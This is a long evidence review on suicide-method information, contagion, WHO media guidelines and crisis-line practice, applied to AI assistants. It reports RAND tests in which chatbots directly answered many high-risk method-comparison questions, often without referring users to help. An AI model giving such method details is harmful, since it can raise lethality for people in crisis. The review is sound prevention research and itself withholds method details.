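*Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death* (Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2024) compared monthly suicide deaths in the United States from 2010 to 2021 with the number of searches for the names of websites that promote suicide. Among people aged 10 to 24, deaths by two groups of methods were higher in months with more searches, deaths by a third group of methods were lower in the months that followed, and total deaths showed no association with searches. That pattern would fit people changing methods. Among adults under 65, total deaths were about 10% higher in the month after searches reached a high level.

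A second statistical model gave almost the opposite result, with an association for total deaths among young people and none among adults. A result that depends this much on the model is weak evidence about whether such sites increase the number of deaths. Search counts also can't show whether the people who searched were the people who died.

According to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025), at least 133 people in the UK have died by a method that an online forum promoted, and these deaths began to rise in 2019. The foundation, a suicide-prevention charity that campaigns for online regulation, does not name the forum or the method. It examined 47 reports in which coroners had warned public bodies after a death connected with the method or with such forums, and in 40 of them the coroners called for action. Coroners raised concerns about suicide forums in one report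 in the six years before 2019 and in at least 29 from 2019 onward. They also warned repeatedly that people could obtain what they needed too easily.

These reports are the best evidence on acquisition because they follow individual people from a website to a purchase to a death. But they can't isolate the effect of information, because the forum's members also encouraged one another, told newcomers where to buy things and in some cases groomed them. A factual answer from an assistant would do only part of that. We also can't tell from a count of 133 deaths by one method how many of those people would have died anyway.

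### What people do when they search

Biddle, Donovan and colleagues (2008), in *Suicide and the internet*, tried to find out what a suicidal person would see online. In May 2007 they entered 12 search terms about methods into the four most popular search engines and examined the first ten results of each search, 480 in all. According to HealthDay's *Suicide Data on Web Mostly Not Preventive* (2008), just under half of the 240 different sites offered information about methods. Almost a fifth of the results led to sites devoted to suicide, and half of those appeared to encourage it or make it easier. Paul and colleagues report that by 2014, 54% of results from such searches had factual information about highly lethal methods, about three times the share in 2007.

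What people find online about suicide depends heavily on how they word the search. Till and Niederkrotenthaler (2014) found that online material about suicide was on the whole more protective than harmful, but that professional help ranked low when people searched for methods. Singaravelu, Stewart and colleagues examined 314 websites in *Information-Seeking on the Internet* and similarly found that general searches about suicide or self-harm led mostly to positive or preventive pages. Searches for methods led to pages with a more negative tone, so the people in most danger are likely to see the least help.

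Most people who attempt suicide do not seem to research it online first. *Priorities for suicide prevention* (Biddle, Derges and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of more than 1,500 people treated in hospital after an attempt. Of these, 8% said they had used the internet in connection with it, rising to 12% among those aged 16 to 24 and 24% among those with high suicidal intent. Half of the patients the researchers then interviewed had carried out an attempt based on what they found. If those patients were typical, about 4% of all the attempts were based on online research. The true figure may be higher because some patients will not have admitted to searching. The research also predates AI assistants.

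Interviews show how knowledge of suicide methods leads to the choice of one. *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* (Biddle, Derges and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 13 young people from the general population and 20 hospital patients who had harmed themselves. The young people mostly browsed without a clear aim. About half saw material on methods, often by following one link to another, and they nearly always looked at it superficially. About three quarters had looked for help.

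Three quarters of the patients, by contrast, had set out to research methods. Their searches became more specific as their intent grew, and many checked one source against another. Half looked into things they already had around them, so they did not need to acquire anything. Six bought something online. Some had survived an earlier attempt and wanted to be more certain of the next one. In such cases, information could raise case fatality even if it never changed the number of attempts.

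But researching methods also led some patients to rule one out, and the interviews can't show what any of them would have done without that research. Their searching was at least as much a result of intent as a cause of it.

The same problem affects studies of people who died. *Online harms?*, a UK study of suicides by young people, identified 68 who had searched for information about methods. The records showed which methods 33 of them had looked up, and 21 of those 33 (nearly two thirds) died by a method they had looked up. But the 68 also had higher rates of isolation, illness and earlier self-harm than the other young people who died, and the study included nobody who had searched and lived.

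### What AI assistants supply

Studies of assistants so far cover only the first link, and only the assistant's side of it. In the 2025 RAND tests that Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, replies were fairly consistent for the most and least dangerous questions but varied widely for those in between.

RAND's newer study has a similar result. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions to five leading assistants in March 2026, asking each question 100 times. Mental health clinicians had already rated how risky each question would be to answer. In the companies' own apps, the assistants directly answered 4.6% of the very-high-risk questions and 48.4% of the high-risk ones, most of which asked for comparisons between methods. About a quarter of these direct answers did not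 refer the person to any help.

Cantor and colleagues recorded whether a reply gave specific information in response to the question, but did not grade how harmful it was, so a reply they counted as direct was not necessarily dangerous. They sent only single messages in English, so they could not see what happens when someone asks a series of questions. They also warn that products other companies build on the same models may lack the protections in the main apps, which leaves those companies to supply their own.

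*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, lists information about lethality among the risks of general-purpose chatbots. It cites the 2025 RAND tests as evidence and a second study as corroboration. But the second study found that 48% of the chatbot apps it tested never directed suicidal users to emergency services, which has no bearing on whether the apps give out details about methods.

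None of these studies followed the people who ask assistants about methods, so the claim that method detail from an assistant causes deaths is an inference from older evidence about books, news and websites. The inference is reasonable because each step has some support, but nobody can yet quantify the effect.

### "The information is only a search away"

Withholding facts about methods may seem pointless if people can find them with a search engine. The Bristol researchers who ran the 2007 audit accepted part of this argument. According to the University of Bristol, they thought people could easily get round efforts to remove detailed descriptions of methods from the web, and they suggested helping prevention sites rank higher in search results instead.

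One reply is that effort matters. British rules on the size of medicine packs only made it less convenient to buy a large amount, and deaths still fell. Reading several websites also takes effort, and a crisis may pass in the meantime. But it is an inference that mental effort works like a trip to a second shop, and the patients in Biddle's interviews were willing to read a good deal. Effort is more likely to matter for people like the young browsers, who rarely looked at anything in depth.

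An assistant can also fit its answer to the person. Readers of a web page have to work out for themselves whether it applies to them. Half of the hospital patients were trying to work this out for things they had at home. An assistant that knew someone's circumstances could work it out for them and then clear up whatever they still didn't understand. In its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, Samaritans, the British helpline charity, includes exposure to information about methods among its concerns about long conversations with chatbots.

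Searching for facts also exposed the patients to other people's stories and offers of support. Some avoided personal accounts of suicide because these made it feel too real and weakened their resolve, and most did not ask other people questions online because they did not want to be influenced. An assistant, unlike a search engine, would let them ask follow-up questions without encountering those stories or offers. Nobody has tested whether this makes an attempt more likely.

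Search engines also show crisis lines beside their results, which an assistant would leave out if it only answered the question. The interviews suggest that this kind of help reaches some people and not others. One young person in the community sample clicked on what seemed to be a page about methods, found a sincere plea not to go through with suicide, put the phone down and went to sleep. A hospital patient who came across a similar page was only annoyed, and others deliberately ignored support links when their suicidal thoughts were intense.

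The easy availability of method information is also a weaker argument for providing it than it seems. If the facts are easy to find, a novelist or student loses very little when an assistant withholds them. The greater worry is that someone in danger will leave the conversation and end up on a forum where strangers encourage suicide. That is a reason for the assistant to keep talking with them after declining to give method details, however easy those details are to find.

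### The right to know

The objection from autonomy applies whether or not information about a method works like access to it. Competent adults make many dangerous decisions about their own lives, and in most areas nobody keeps facts from them for their own good. On this view, having information is different from acting on it, and an assistant that withholds it treats every adult as a patient. Legislatures that permit assisted dying have accepted that some people may reasonably choose to die, so it seems odd for a software company to be stricter than they are.

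Websites that promote suicide make a cruder version of the argument. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality* describes sites that present society and its institutions as a threat to a "natural right" to end one's life, and that reach many vulnerable people, including some who went online looking for help. The argument isn't wrong just because these sites use it, but they show that information justified by the rights of competent adults also reaches vulnerable people. The 1991 book had the same problem, since it was meant for people with terminal illnesses but anyone could buy it.

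Assisted dying laws usually require doctors to check that the person is eligible, understands the decision and is acting freely, and many also require repeated requests or a waiting period. These laws give an eligible person access to that procedure, which is different from a general right to instructions. An assistant can't carry out any of these checks, but it can explain what the law allows, who qualifies, how to raise the subject with a doctor, what palliative care can do and how to refuse treatment in advance, without giving details of methods.

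Many suicidal crises are short, so what a person asks for at the worst moment may differ from their settled wishes. Respecting their autonomy could then mean putting those settled wishes ahead of the request. This argument has little force for someone whose wish to die has been stable for years.

An assistant that withholds method detail from everyone also withholds it from competent adults with painful illnesses who live where assisted dying is illegal, or who fall just outside the eligibility rules where it is legal. A developer who accepts this limits those adults' freedom in order to protect other people whom the assistant cannot tell apart from them. Evidence about deaths can inform that choice, but how much weight to give each side is a moral judgement.

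The autonomy argument is much stronger against an assistant that refuses to discuss suicide at all than against one that withholds only instructions. People have good reasons to talk about wanting to die, about illness and about the law, and none of those conversations requires instructions.

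## Suicide contagion and the guidelines written against it

Suicides often become more common for a few weeks after a widely reported suicide, and the news reaches many people who were not looking for information about methods. The contagion effect is a rise in suicides after exposure to another suicide or to reports of it. Researchers also call it the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, who dies by suicide. The book gained a reputation for causing deaths across Europe, and several countries banned it, although the evidence was only anecdotal.

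People ask AI assistants about celebrities who have died, use them to write fiction and role-play, and sometimes ask them for a farewell note. Safe-messaging guidelines, which are rules for speaking publicly about suicide without encouraging imitation, cover much of the same material. But they were written mainly for newspapers and broadcasters, whereas an assistant talks with people privately and seldom breaks the news of a death. A developer therefore has to know the reason for each rule before deciding whether it applies to an assistant.

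### Why one suicide might lead to another

One proposed mechanism is identification, in which readers who see themselves in the person who died may feel that suicide is an option for them too. *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide*, a study of Austrian press reports, found the strongest evidence of imitation among people of the same sex and age group as the person in the report. A rise in similar suicides was less likely when the report described the person as a suspected or convicted criminal, perhaps because fewer readers identified with them.

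A broader explanation is social learning, the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory that people learn partly by watching what others do and what happens to them afterwards. If coverage of a suicide consists mostly of tributes, a reader may learn that suicide ends pain and earns admiration. Constant coverage of this kind may also make suicide seem a normal response to trouble. The theory also predicts that a story about someone who got through a crisis could teach people how to cope.

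A report can also bring a method to mind, which Florentine and Crane described as cognitive availability. This is the only one of the three mechanisms that doesn't require a story about someone's death. When someone asks an assistant only about a method, the answer doesn't involve such a story, so most research on contagion has little bearing on it. That research is much more relevant when the person asks about a real suicide or wants a fictional one.

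### How large the effect is

The American sociologist David Phillips published the first systematic test in 1974. According to WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists, he identified 33 months over a 20-year period when a suicide was front-page news in the United States, and suicides rose in 26 of them. If a rise and a fall had been equally likely each month, 26 or more rises would occur by chance about once in 1,500 tries.

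More than a hundred studies of very uneven quality followed. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined those that compared suicides before media reports with suicides up to two months after them. It included 31 studies, but its main results leave out the 11 most open to bias. In 14 studies of celebrity deaths, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over four weeks. In 11 studies where the media had reported the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).

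The two figures suggest that coverage does more than change which method people use. Suppose a country normally has 1,000 suicides a month, 250 of them by the method a celebrity used. A 30% rise in that method would mean 75 more deaths, while a 13% rise overall would mean 130 more, so the other 55 would involve other methods. This is only an illustration, because the two averages come from partly different sets of studies. If the method normally accounted for more than about 43% of suicides, the increase in its use could explain the whole rise.

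By contrast, the total number of suicides did not detectably rise after the 1991 book of instructions was published. This may mean that a story about a person raises the number of suicides more than instructions do. But far more people hear about a celebrity's death than read that book, so the comparison is loose.

The studies of media reports are natural experiments too, and most of the 31 used interrupted time series analysis to allow for existing trends. Timing also helps, because a celebrity's date of death is unlikely to depend on how many other people are about to attempt suicide. Another event in the same weeks could still distort the result, and coroners may be more likely to record a doubtful death as suicide when suicide is in the news.

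Studies of whole populations also can't show whether the people who died had seen the coverage. An Austrian study that WHO describes offers some evidence that they had, because suicides after a celebrity's death rose most in the regions where the newspaper covering it sold best. WHO also rejects the idea that coverage only brings forward deaths that would have happened anyway, because no matching fall follows the rise.

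The 13% is an average of very different results. Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after the deaths of other public figures, some of whom were regional politicians few people would have recognised. Three of the 14 studies concerned the same American actor, and when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only the best of the three, the average fell to 10%. They also found signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished, which would make the true average lower still.

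For suicide reporting in general, the estimated increase in suicides was only 0.2% per additional article, which was not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance, because twenty additional articles at that rate would mean a 4% rise, with a confidence interval from a 6% fall to a 17% rise. The five studies behind the estimate also mixed all kinds of articles, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones could have cancelled out.

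The content of a report seems to matter. WHO cites American research on teenage suicide clusters, which found that newspaper stories about the first death were often more prominent, explicit and detailed than stories about suicides that no cluster followed. The risk seems highest in the first three days after a report and usually levels off within about two weeks.

### Stories of coping

The Papageno effect is the opposite of contagion, a fall in suicides after people hear how someone survived a crisis. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) named it in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. Papageno believes he has lost the woman he loves and prepares to end his life, until three boys remind him that he has other options.

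"Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide" examined 497 articles about suicide that appeared in 11 Austrian newspapers in the first half of 2005. For each article, it compared the suicide rate in the week after publication with the rate in an earlier week, in the areas where the newspaper had many readers. Suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had thought about suicide but had not acted on it, and to rise after multiple reports of the same death and after articles that repeated myths about suicide.

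Only 26 of the articles were mainly about suicidal thoughts, and the correlation was small (−0.15). The researchers tested about 45 features of the articles, so two or three would probably have looked significant by chance. Eleven did, which chance would not easily explain, but any one of them could still be a chance result. Articles that gave contact details for a support service were followed by slightly more suicides. The details themselves probably didn't do harm, since newspapers tended to put expert advice and helpful information in the same articles as alarming claims about an epidemic.

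Several features that guidelines warn against had no significant link with suicides, including step-by-step accounts of a method, quotations from suicide notes, single-cause explanations and the word "suicide" in the headline. A study of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and the 2020 meta-analysis provides better evidence that reporting a method matters. But there is much less evidence for the individual rules than for the general finding that coverage can cause harm.

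Randomised trials can test stories of coping more directly, because researchers can ethically show people a hopeful story. Early trials recruited mainly people at low risk, and later ones recruited more vulnerable people. *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation* describes a trial in people who had recently thought about or attempted suicide. According to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, the 266 adults in the trial read an article about someone who had been suicidal, a similar article about a mental health expert, or something unrelated. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial with 172 patients, nearly all of them in hospital. *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by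 and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 299 teenagers watched either a video about a boy who got help for suicidal thoughts or one on an unrelated subject.

Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of trials of this kind in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*. They found a reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people, which WHO describes as small yet meaningful. Participants reported their thoughts soon after seeing a story, or at most a few weeks later, so the trials cannot show whether the stories prevent deaths.

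The best-known evidence on deaths concerns a song by the American rapper Logic, whose title was the phone number of the national crisis line. WHO summarises a 2021 study of the 34 days when the song attracted the most public attention. The line received about 9,000 more calls than earlier trends predicted (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%).

The extra calls are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. There was one fewer death for every 37 additional calls, so about 2.7% of the callers would have had to be within weeks of death, even if the calls saved all of them. Only about 2% of people treated in hospital for self-harm die by suicide within a year. Either the song helped many people who never called, perhaps through its story of someone who finds a reason to live, or the estimate of 245 fewer deaths is too high. The study had no comparison group of people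 who couldn't hear the song.

### The rules for journalists

WHO published its first guide for the media in 2000 and now produces it with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The 2023 edition has 14 rules. Journalists should:

1. say where people can get help;
2. give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention;
3. report how people cope with suicidal thoughts and find help;
4. take particular care with celebrity suicides;
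5. take care when interviewing bereaved people or people who have been suicidal themselves;
6. recognise that covering suicide may affect journalists too.

They should not:

7. make suicide the top story or repeat such stories unduly;
8. describe the method;
9. name or describe the place;
10. sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution;
11. reduce a suicide to a single cause;
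12. use sensational headlines;
13. use photographs, footage, recordings or social media links;
14. report the details of a suicide note.

American advice is much the same. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued reporting recommendations in 1994. In Psychiatric News' *Experts Advise Media on Responsible Suicide Reporting*, the psychiatrist Herbert Hendin recommended leaving out methods altogether and explaining the causes behind a death, so that readers with similar problems would seek treatment. The American Association of Suicidology's *Media Reporting* page now refers journalists to the WHO guide. Action Alliance's *National Recommendations for Depicting Suicide* covers film and television.

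The #chatsafe guidelines address something closer to what an assistant does. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, wrote them for young people who talk about suicide online, often with one another. WHO recommends them to help young people have these conversations safely. *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* describes a campaign that the project's researchers designed with young people. The participants asked for advice on helping others, information on where to get help, characters they could identify with, and true stories of people their age who had coped with suicidal thoughts.

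### Vienna, and whether guidelines save lives

The best-known test of media guidelines took place in Vienna, where subway suicides increased sharply from 1984 and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention drew up guidelines and discussed them with the press. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of that year and stayed low for five years. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck), which counts attempts as well as deaths, reports a fall of more than 80% from the first half of 1987 to the second.

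A fall this sudden, large and lasting is hard to dismiss. But the association stepped in when the numbers were unusually high, and such numbers tend to fall back anyway. There was also no comparison city that had a similar rise but no guidelines.

WHO also reports that Vienna's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. The 75% fall in subway suicides could account for all of that only if more than a quarter of the city's suicides had taken place on the subway, so something else was probably lowering the rate as well. Sonneck concluded in *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)* that if media reports influence suicides, they do so substantially only for particular methods.

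Besides writing more carefully, the newspapers in Vienna also agreed to stop reporting individual cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence for not reporting a particular kind of death than for most of the 14 rules. For an assistant, it supports withholding details but not refusing to answer, because a newspaper can leave out a story without abandoning any reader, while an assistant that says nothing leaves the person who wrote to it without a reply.

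Later research has not settled whether guidelines save lives. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, the share of stories that followed the rule against describing methods rose by about a third. Journalists also gave more accurate information and less often attributed suicide to a single cause. Adherence to the other rules did not clearly improve.

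Only three of the studies measured suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm, which is plausible, but these three studies are too imprecise to show it. Suicides fell most in Austria, especially in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines, so persuading editors may matter as much as the text. An AI developer can more easily get its rules followed because it can train its own model to follow them, although its safeguards may still fail.

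### Which rules apply to a private conversation

WHO wrote its rules for journalists, so applying them to an assistant means working from the reason for each rule. A news report reaches a large audience, few of whom are in danger, while a private reply reaches one person who may be in much more danger than the average reader but can also answer back. Like an editor, though, a developer makes choices that affect many people, because a pattern in the model's replies will affect everyone who asks a similar question.

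| WHO's rule | Does it apply? | What it means for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to get help | Yes | Name one or two services the person can reach |
| Give accurate facts | Yes | State the fact without first repeating the myth |
| Report stories of coping | Partly | Use real accounts, and never present an invented one as true |
| Take care with celebrity suicides | Yes | Talk about the person's life and the loss, and leave out the method |
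| Take care when interviewing | Partly | Don't press a bereaved person for details of the death |
| Recognise the effect on journalists | Not to the software | Support staff who read distressing conversations |
| Avoid prominence and repetition | No | A private reply has no front page |
| Don't describe the method | Yes | Withhold method detail |
| Don't name the place | Yes | Don't identify places known for suicides |
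| Don't romanticise or normalise | Yes | Never present death as a solution |
| Don't give a single cause | Yes | Don't say that one event explains a suicide |
| Avoid sensational headlines | Tone only | Use the word "suicide" plainly |
| Avoid images and links | Yes | Don't create or link to images of a suicide |
| Don't report suicide notes | Partly | Don't reproduce a real note or write one for use |

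The rule against describing a method applies most directly to AI assistants, because a vulnerable person can learn from a description wherever they read it. If a journalist decides that the method is essential to a story, the WHO guide advises mentioning it once, in general terms and away from the headline and opening. An assistant helping a history student could do the same, but it should withhold the details if the student asked how the method worked.

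The rule against romanticising suicide probably matters more in a private conversation with an assistant than in a newspaper. A newspaper might describe a dead singer as finally at peace, and a reader may or may not apply this to their own life, but when a man says his family would be better off without him and an assistant agrees, the reply is about that man's own death. The assistant can acknowledge how much pain he is in without accepting his conclusion.

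An assistant needs more tact to avoid single-cause explanations. WHO is concerned that readers going through a break-up, for example, may identify with someone whose suicide is attributed to one. But a man who has lost his job and wants to die may see the job loss as the whole reason, and an assistant that corrected him would sound as if it were not listening. It can acknowledge that losing the job has been devastating and then ask what else has been happening. If he asks about someone else who died by suicide after losing a job, the assistant should say that suicides have several causes and that most people who lose their jobs do not die by suicide.

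The rules on prominence and repetition exist because large headlines reach more people and repeated stories reach them more often. In a private conversation, the person has already raised the subject, so mentioning it lower down in the reply doesn't protect them. Mentioning suicide in several messages while checking on someone's safety is also different from reporting the same death in a newspaper all week. Very long conversations that keep returning to death may have their own risks, but studies that count newspaper articles can't measure them.

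An assistant can use the word "suicide" and still follow the guidelines. WHO's guide discourages the word in headlines, where it attracts attention, but uses it throughout its own advice and recommends phrases such as "died by suicide". It also lists as a common myth the belief that talking about suicide encourages it. Crisis counsellors routinely ask about suicide in plain words. If an assistant used euphemisms, it and the user could each be unsure what the other meant.

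WHO also advises against the phrases "committed suicide", which implies a crime, and "successful suicide", which implies a good outcome. An assistant can avoid these phrases itself without correcting someone in distress who uses them.

WHO recommends naming only a few sources of help, because a long list can overwhelm people and leave them unsure which to choose. It also recommends checking the contact details regularly. When correcting myths, it advises putting the facts first, since people who read a list of myths and facts tend to remember the myths. If someone says that people who want to die will always find a way, an assistant can reply that most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

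An assistant needs to take more care than a newspaper with stories of coping, because it has no crisis of its own to describe. If it presented an invented survivor as real, it would be deceiving the user, who might later find out. It could instead mention a published account, or ask what got the user through an earlier bad night, so that the story is the user's own. WHO warns that heroic or miraculous recoveries can seem out of reach to people in crisis, so a modest story is probably better than an inspiring one.

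### Stories, role-play and farewell notes

Most people who ask for help with fiction about suicide are in fact writing something. The 2020 meta-analysis left fiction out, and other research on films and television dramas is mixed. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier studies in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*. Some of those studies found no rise in suicides, and others found a harmful effect. WHO's *Preventing suicide: A resource for filmmakers* and the Action Alliance recommendations both accept that fictional suicides can lead to real ones.

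That evidence is about finished works with large audiences. A story written on request may be read only by the person who asked for it, who can choose how closely the main character resembles them. If identification drives contagion, the most worrying story is one in which a character with the reader's age, job and troubles dies by suicide and everyone else is shown as better off. A story in which the same character survives the crisis might help, for the same reasons that stories of coping seem to. Nobody yet knows how strong either effect would be.

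Under these rules, a novel can still depict a suicide, the months before it and the damage afterwards, as long as it gives the suicide several causes and leaves out instructions. The scene can end before the act, and the story can resume with the person who receives the news. WHO encourages writers for stage and screen to include characters who cope with their problems and find help, and to show that change is possible even in desperate circumstances. An assistant can usefully offer this advice, but it would be a poor collaborator if it insisted on a hopeful ending, because a writer may have good reasons for a bleak one.

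An assistant should withhold the same details about suicide methods in a story as anywhere else, because a reader can learn a method from a character's accurate explanation just as well as from a direct answer. These details are seldom necessary to the scene, since most readers care more about what a character feels and what the others fail to notice than about the technique.

Role-play differs from a written story because the person takes part in it. If social learning works partly through practice, acting out a suicide could have more effect than reading about one, although the research on newspapers and films can't test this. The assistant's role matters too. A volunteer training for a crisis line might want it to play a distressed caller, which it can do without mentioning methods. It should not play a partner who urges the user to die, or a dead relative who invites the user to join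 them, because both roles present death as something to hope for.

A user may also speak through a character to say what they can't say directly. If the character's circumstances begin to match what the user has said about their own life, the assistant can pause the role-play and ask whether any of the story is about them. OpenAI's principles for teenagers go further and tell the model to refuse role-play about self-harm. That removes the risk of rehearsal, but if the assistant ends the conversation as well as the role-play, it may also lose the chance to ask.

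Requests for farewell notes are the hardest of these to judge from the research on contagion. WHO tells journalists not to publish such notes because they can romanticise a death, encourage readers to identify with the person who died, and distress the family. Those reasons apply fairly well when a student wants a real note reproduced, and the assistant can discuss what researchers have learned from such notes without quoting one. WHO's reasons apply less well to someone who wants a note written for their own use, since nobody is publishing anything.

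The better reason to decline to write a farewell note is that the person may be preparing to die. WHO points out that most suicides follow warning signs in what someone says or does, and a request for a note could be one of them. Writing the note would also mean setting out, in the person's own voice, why their death makes sense. The assistant can say that it won't write it, ask directly whether the person is thinking of killing themselves, and continue the conversation. It could then offer to help write a message telling a friend how bad things have become and asking them to come over.

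Some requests only sound like requests for a suicide note. A woman with a terminal illness may want to write letters for her children to open on their birthdays, and an assistant should help her as it would with any family letter. If a playwright needs the audience to know that a character left a note, the scene can show a sister reading it and putting it away without revealing the words, which also follows WHO's advice.

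## What crisis counsellors do and what it achieves

Crisis counsellors already do most of what an assistant would do in providing engaged support. They talk with strangers, often only once, and know little about them beyond what each person says or types. The main American service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres that adopted the 988 number in July 2022. By September 2025, it had received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

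### A call, step by step

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets the rules for every centre in the 988 network, and a supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, explains them. Suppose the man who has lost his job and cannot face telling his family calls 988 instead of writing to an assistant.

The counsellor begins by getting the person to talk and showing that she has understood him. The Lifeline calls this active engagement and requires it with everyone, because it considers a working relationship necessary for judging the danger accurately and for making a plan together.

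The counsellor asks about suicide early, within about five minutes on the phone or five to seven messages in a chat. She can choose her own words, but she must find out whether the person has had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether he has done anything to harm himself today. Counsellors must ask everyone both questions, even people who called about something else. The first question covers several days because some people will admit to an earlier thought before they admit to a present one. She asks the second to find out whether it is safe to keep talking or whether he needs urgent help first.

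He says yes to the first and no to the second, so she must assess his safety more fully. The Lifeline's assessment covers his desire to die, his intent to act on it, his capability of doing so, and the "buffers" that might hold him back, such as people he cares about or plans for next month. When the network first adopted this scheme in 2007, its list of buffers included the caller's engagement with the counsellor, which implies that the conversation itself helps keep him safe.

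The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Adult Emergency Department Brief Suicide Safety Assessment Guide* suggests asking "Do you have a plan to kill yourself?" and then asking the patient to describe it. A detailed plan is more worrying than a vague one, especially if the person already has the means to carry it out. The guide also suggests asking patients for their reasons not to kill themselves. It warns that someone who says they don't need help to stay safe may still be in danger.

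If the man has something dangerous nearby, the counsellor tries, with his agreement, to put some distance between him and it. The Lifeline's rule is to use the least invasive step that will keep him safe, so the counsellor should suggest moving it to another room or asking his sister to come over before bringing up an ambulance.

They then write a safety plan together. The Lifeline's version has six parts, which the man might fill in like this:

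| Part of the plan | What he might write |
|---|---|
| Warning signs | Lying awake adding up the bills |
| Coping strategies | Get out of bed, shower, put the radio on |
| Distractions | The café by the station, which opens at five |
| Personal supports | My sister, and Sam from my old job |
| Professional supports | My doctor, and 988 |
| Safe environment | My sister looks after the things I told the counsellor about |

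At the end of the call, the counsellor offers to ring the caller again if he needs it. If his sister had called about him instead, the counsellor could have set up a three-way call and spoken to him directly. No AI company was known to offer this kind of warm handoff in early 2026.

Many of these steps don't need a professional. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a shorter routine, Question, Persuade and Refer, which trainers teach to members of the public. The trainee asks a person about suicide, persuades them to accept help and finds it for them. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots should be seen the same way, as gatekeepers rather than emergency services.

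Helpers do not always follow the procedure. In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues listened silently to 2,611 calls to an earlier American network, and helpers failed to ask about suicide in about half of the calls where they should have. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from the organisation that runs 988, describes 33 calls where a suicide attempt was already under way. Helpers sent emergency services in only six of them, eight callers changed their minds, and in ten the helper took no step towards a rescue. In response, the network wrote its first rules on imminent risk.

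### When the caller asks about a method

The Lifeline's safety policy has no separate rule for a caller who asks how to kill himself, but its other rules make the counsellor's task fairly clear. The question strongly suggests that he has been thinking about suicide, so she has to ask him about that and then assess his safety. She might say, "I'm not going to help with that, but I'm worried about why you're asking. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?"

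From then on, the counsellor needs to find out roughly what method the caller has in mind and whether he has it with him, so that she can help him put it out of reach. She has no reason to tell him anything about methods and should not do so, even to correct a mistake, since a correction could itself be method detail. Ending the call because of his question would break the rule on active engagement.

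Crisis counsellors withhold details about methods and keep talking with the person, the combination that defines engaged support. An assistant can do the same with fewer questions than a hospital would ask. It needs to know what should be moved out of the person's reach, but a full description of the plan would be of little use and might draw the conversation into whether the plan would work.

### Asking about suicide directly

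Two reviews found no significant evidence that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head, which is a common worry. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, a 2014 review by Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues, found 13 papers on the subject published since 2001, none of which reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation among people who had been asked. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, a later meta-analysis, pooled the results of 13 articles that followed people over time and found no significant harm.

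A few of these studies were randomised trials. They measured distress or suicidal thoughts, so they belong on the second rung of the ladder of evidence. In 2005 Madelyn Gould and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, leaving out the questions about suicide for half of them. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the rest. Among students with depression or a past suicide attempt, those who had been asked were somewhat less distressed.

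*Asking About Suicide Doesn't Trigger Suicidal Ideation* (Shaughnessy, 2012) summarises a British trial by Mike Crawford and colleagues among general practice patients with signs of depression. Patients asked about suicide had 12% lower odds of later feeling that life was not worth living, but the confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 18% higher, so the trial can't exclude a small harmful effect. The staff enrolling patients could also have known which group the next patient would join. The Mental Elf's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports a 2026 study by Hennefield and colleagues that extended the finding to repeated screening of preteen children.

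For practical purposes, the evidence is strong enough to conclude that asking someone a single, plainly worded question about suicide is safe. The evidence is weaker on whether asking affects suicide attempts, which were too rare to measure in most of these studies. None of the studies tested an AI assistant asking the question, but many participants answered written questionnaires, so the question seems to be safe even without a human voice.

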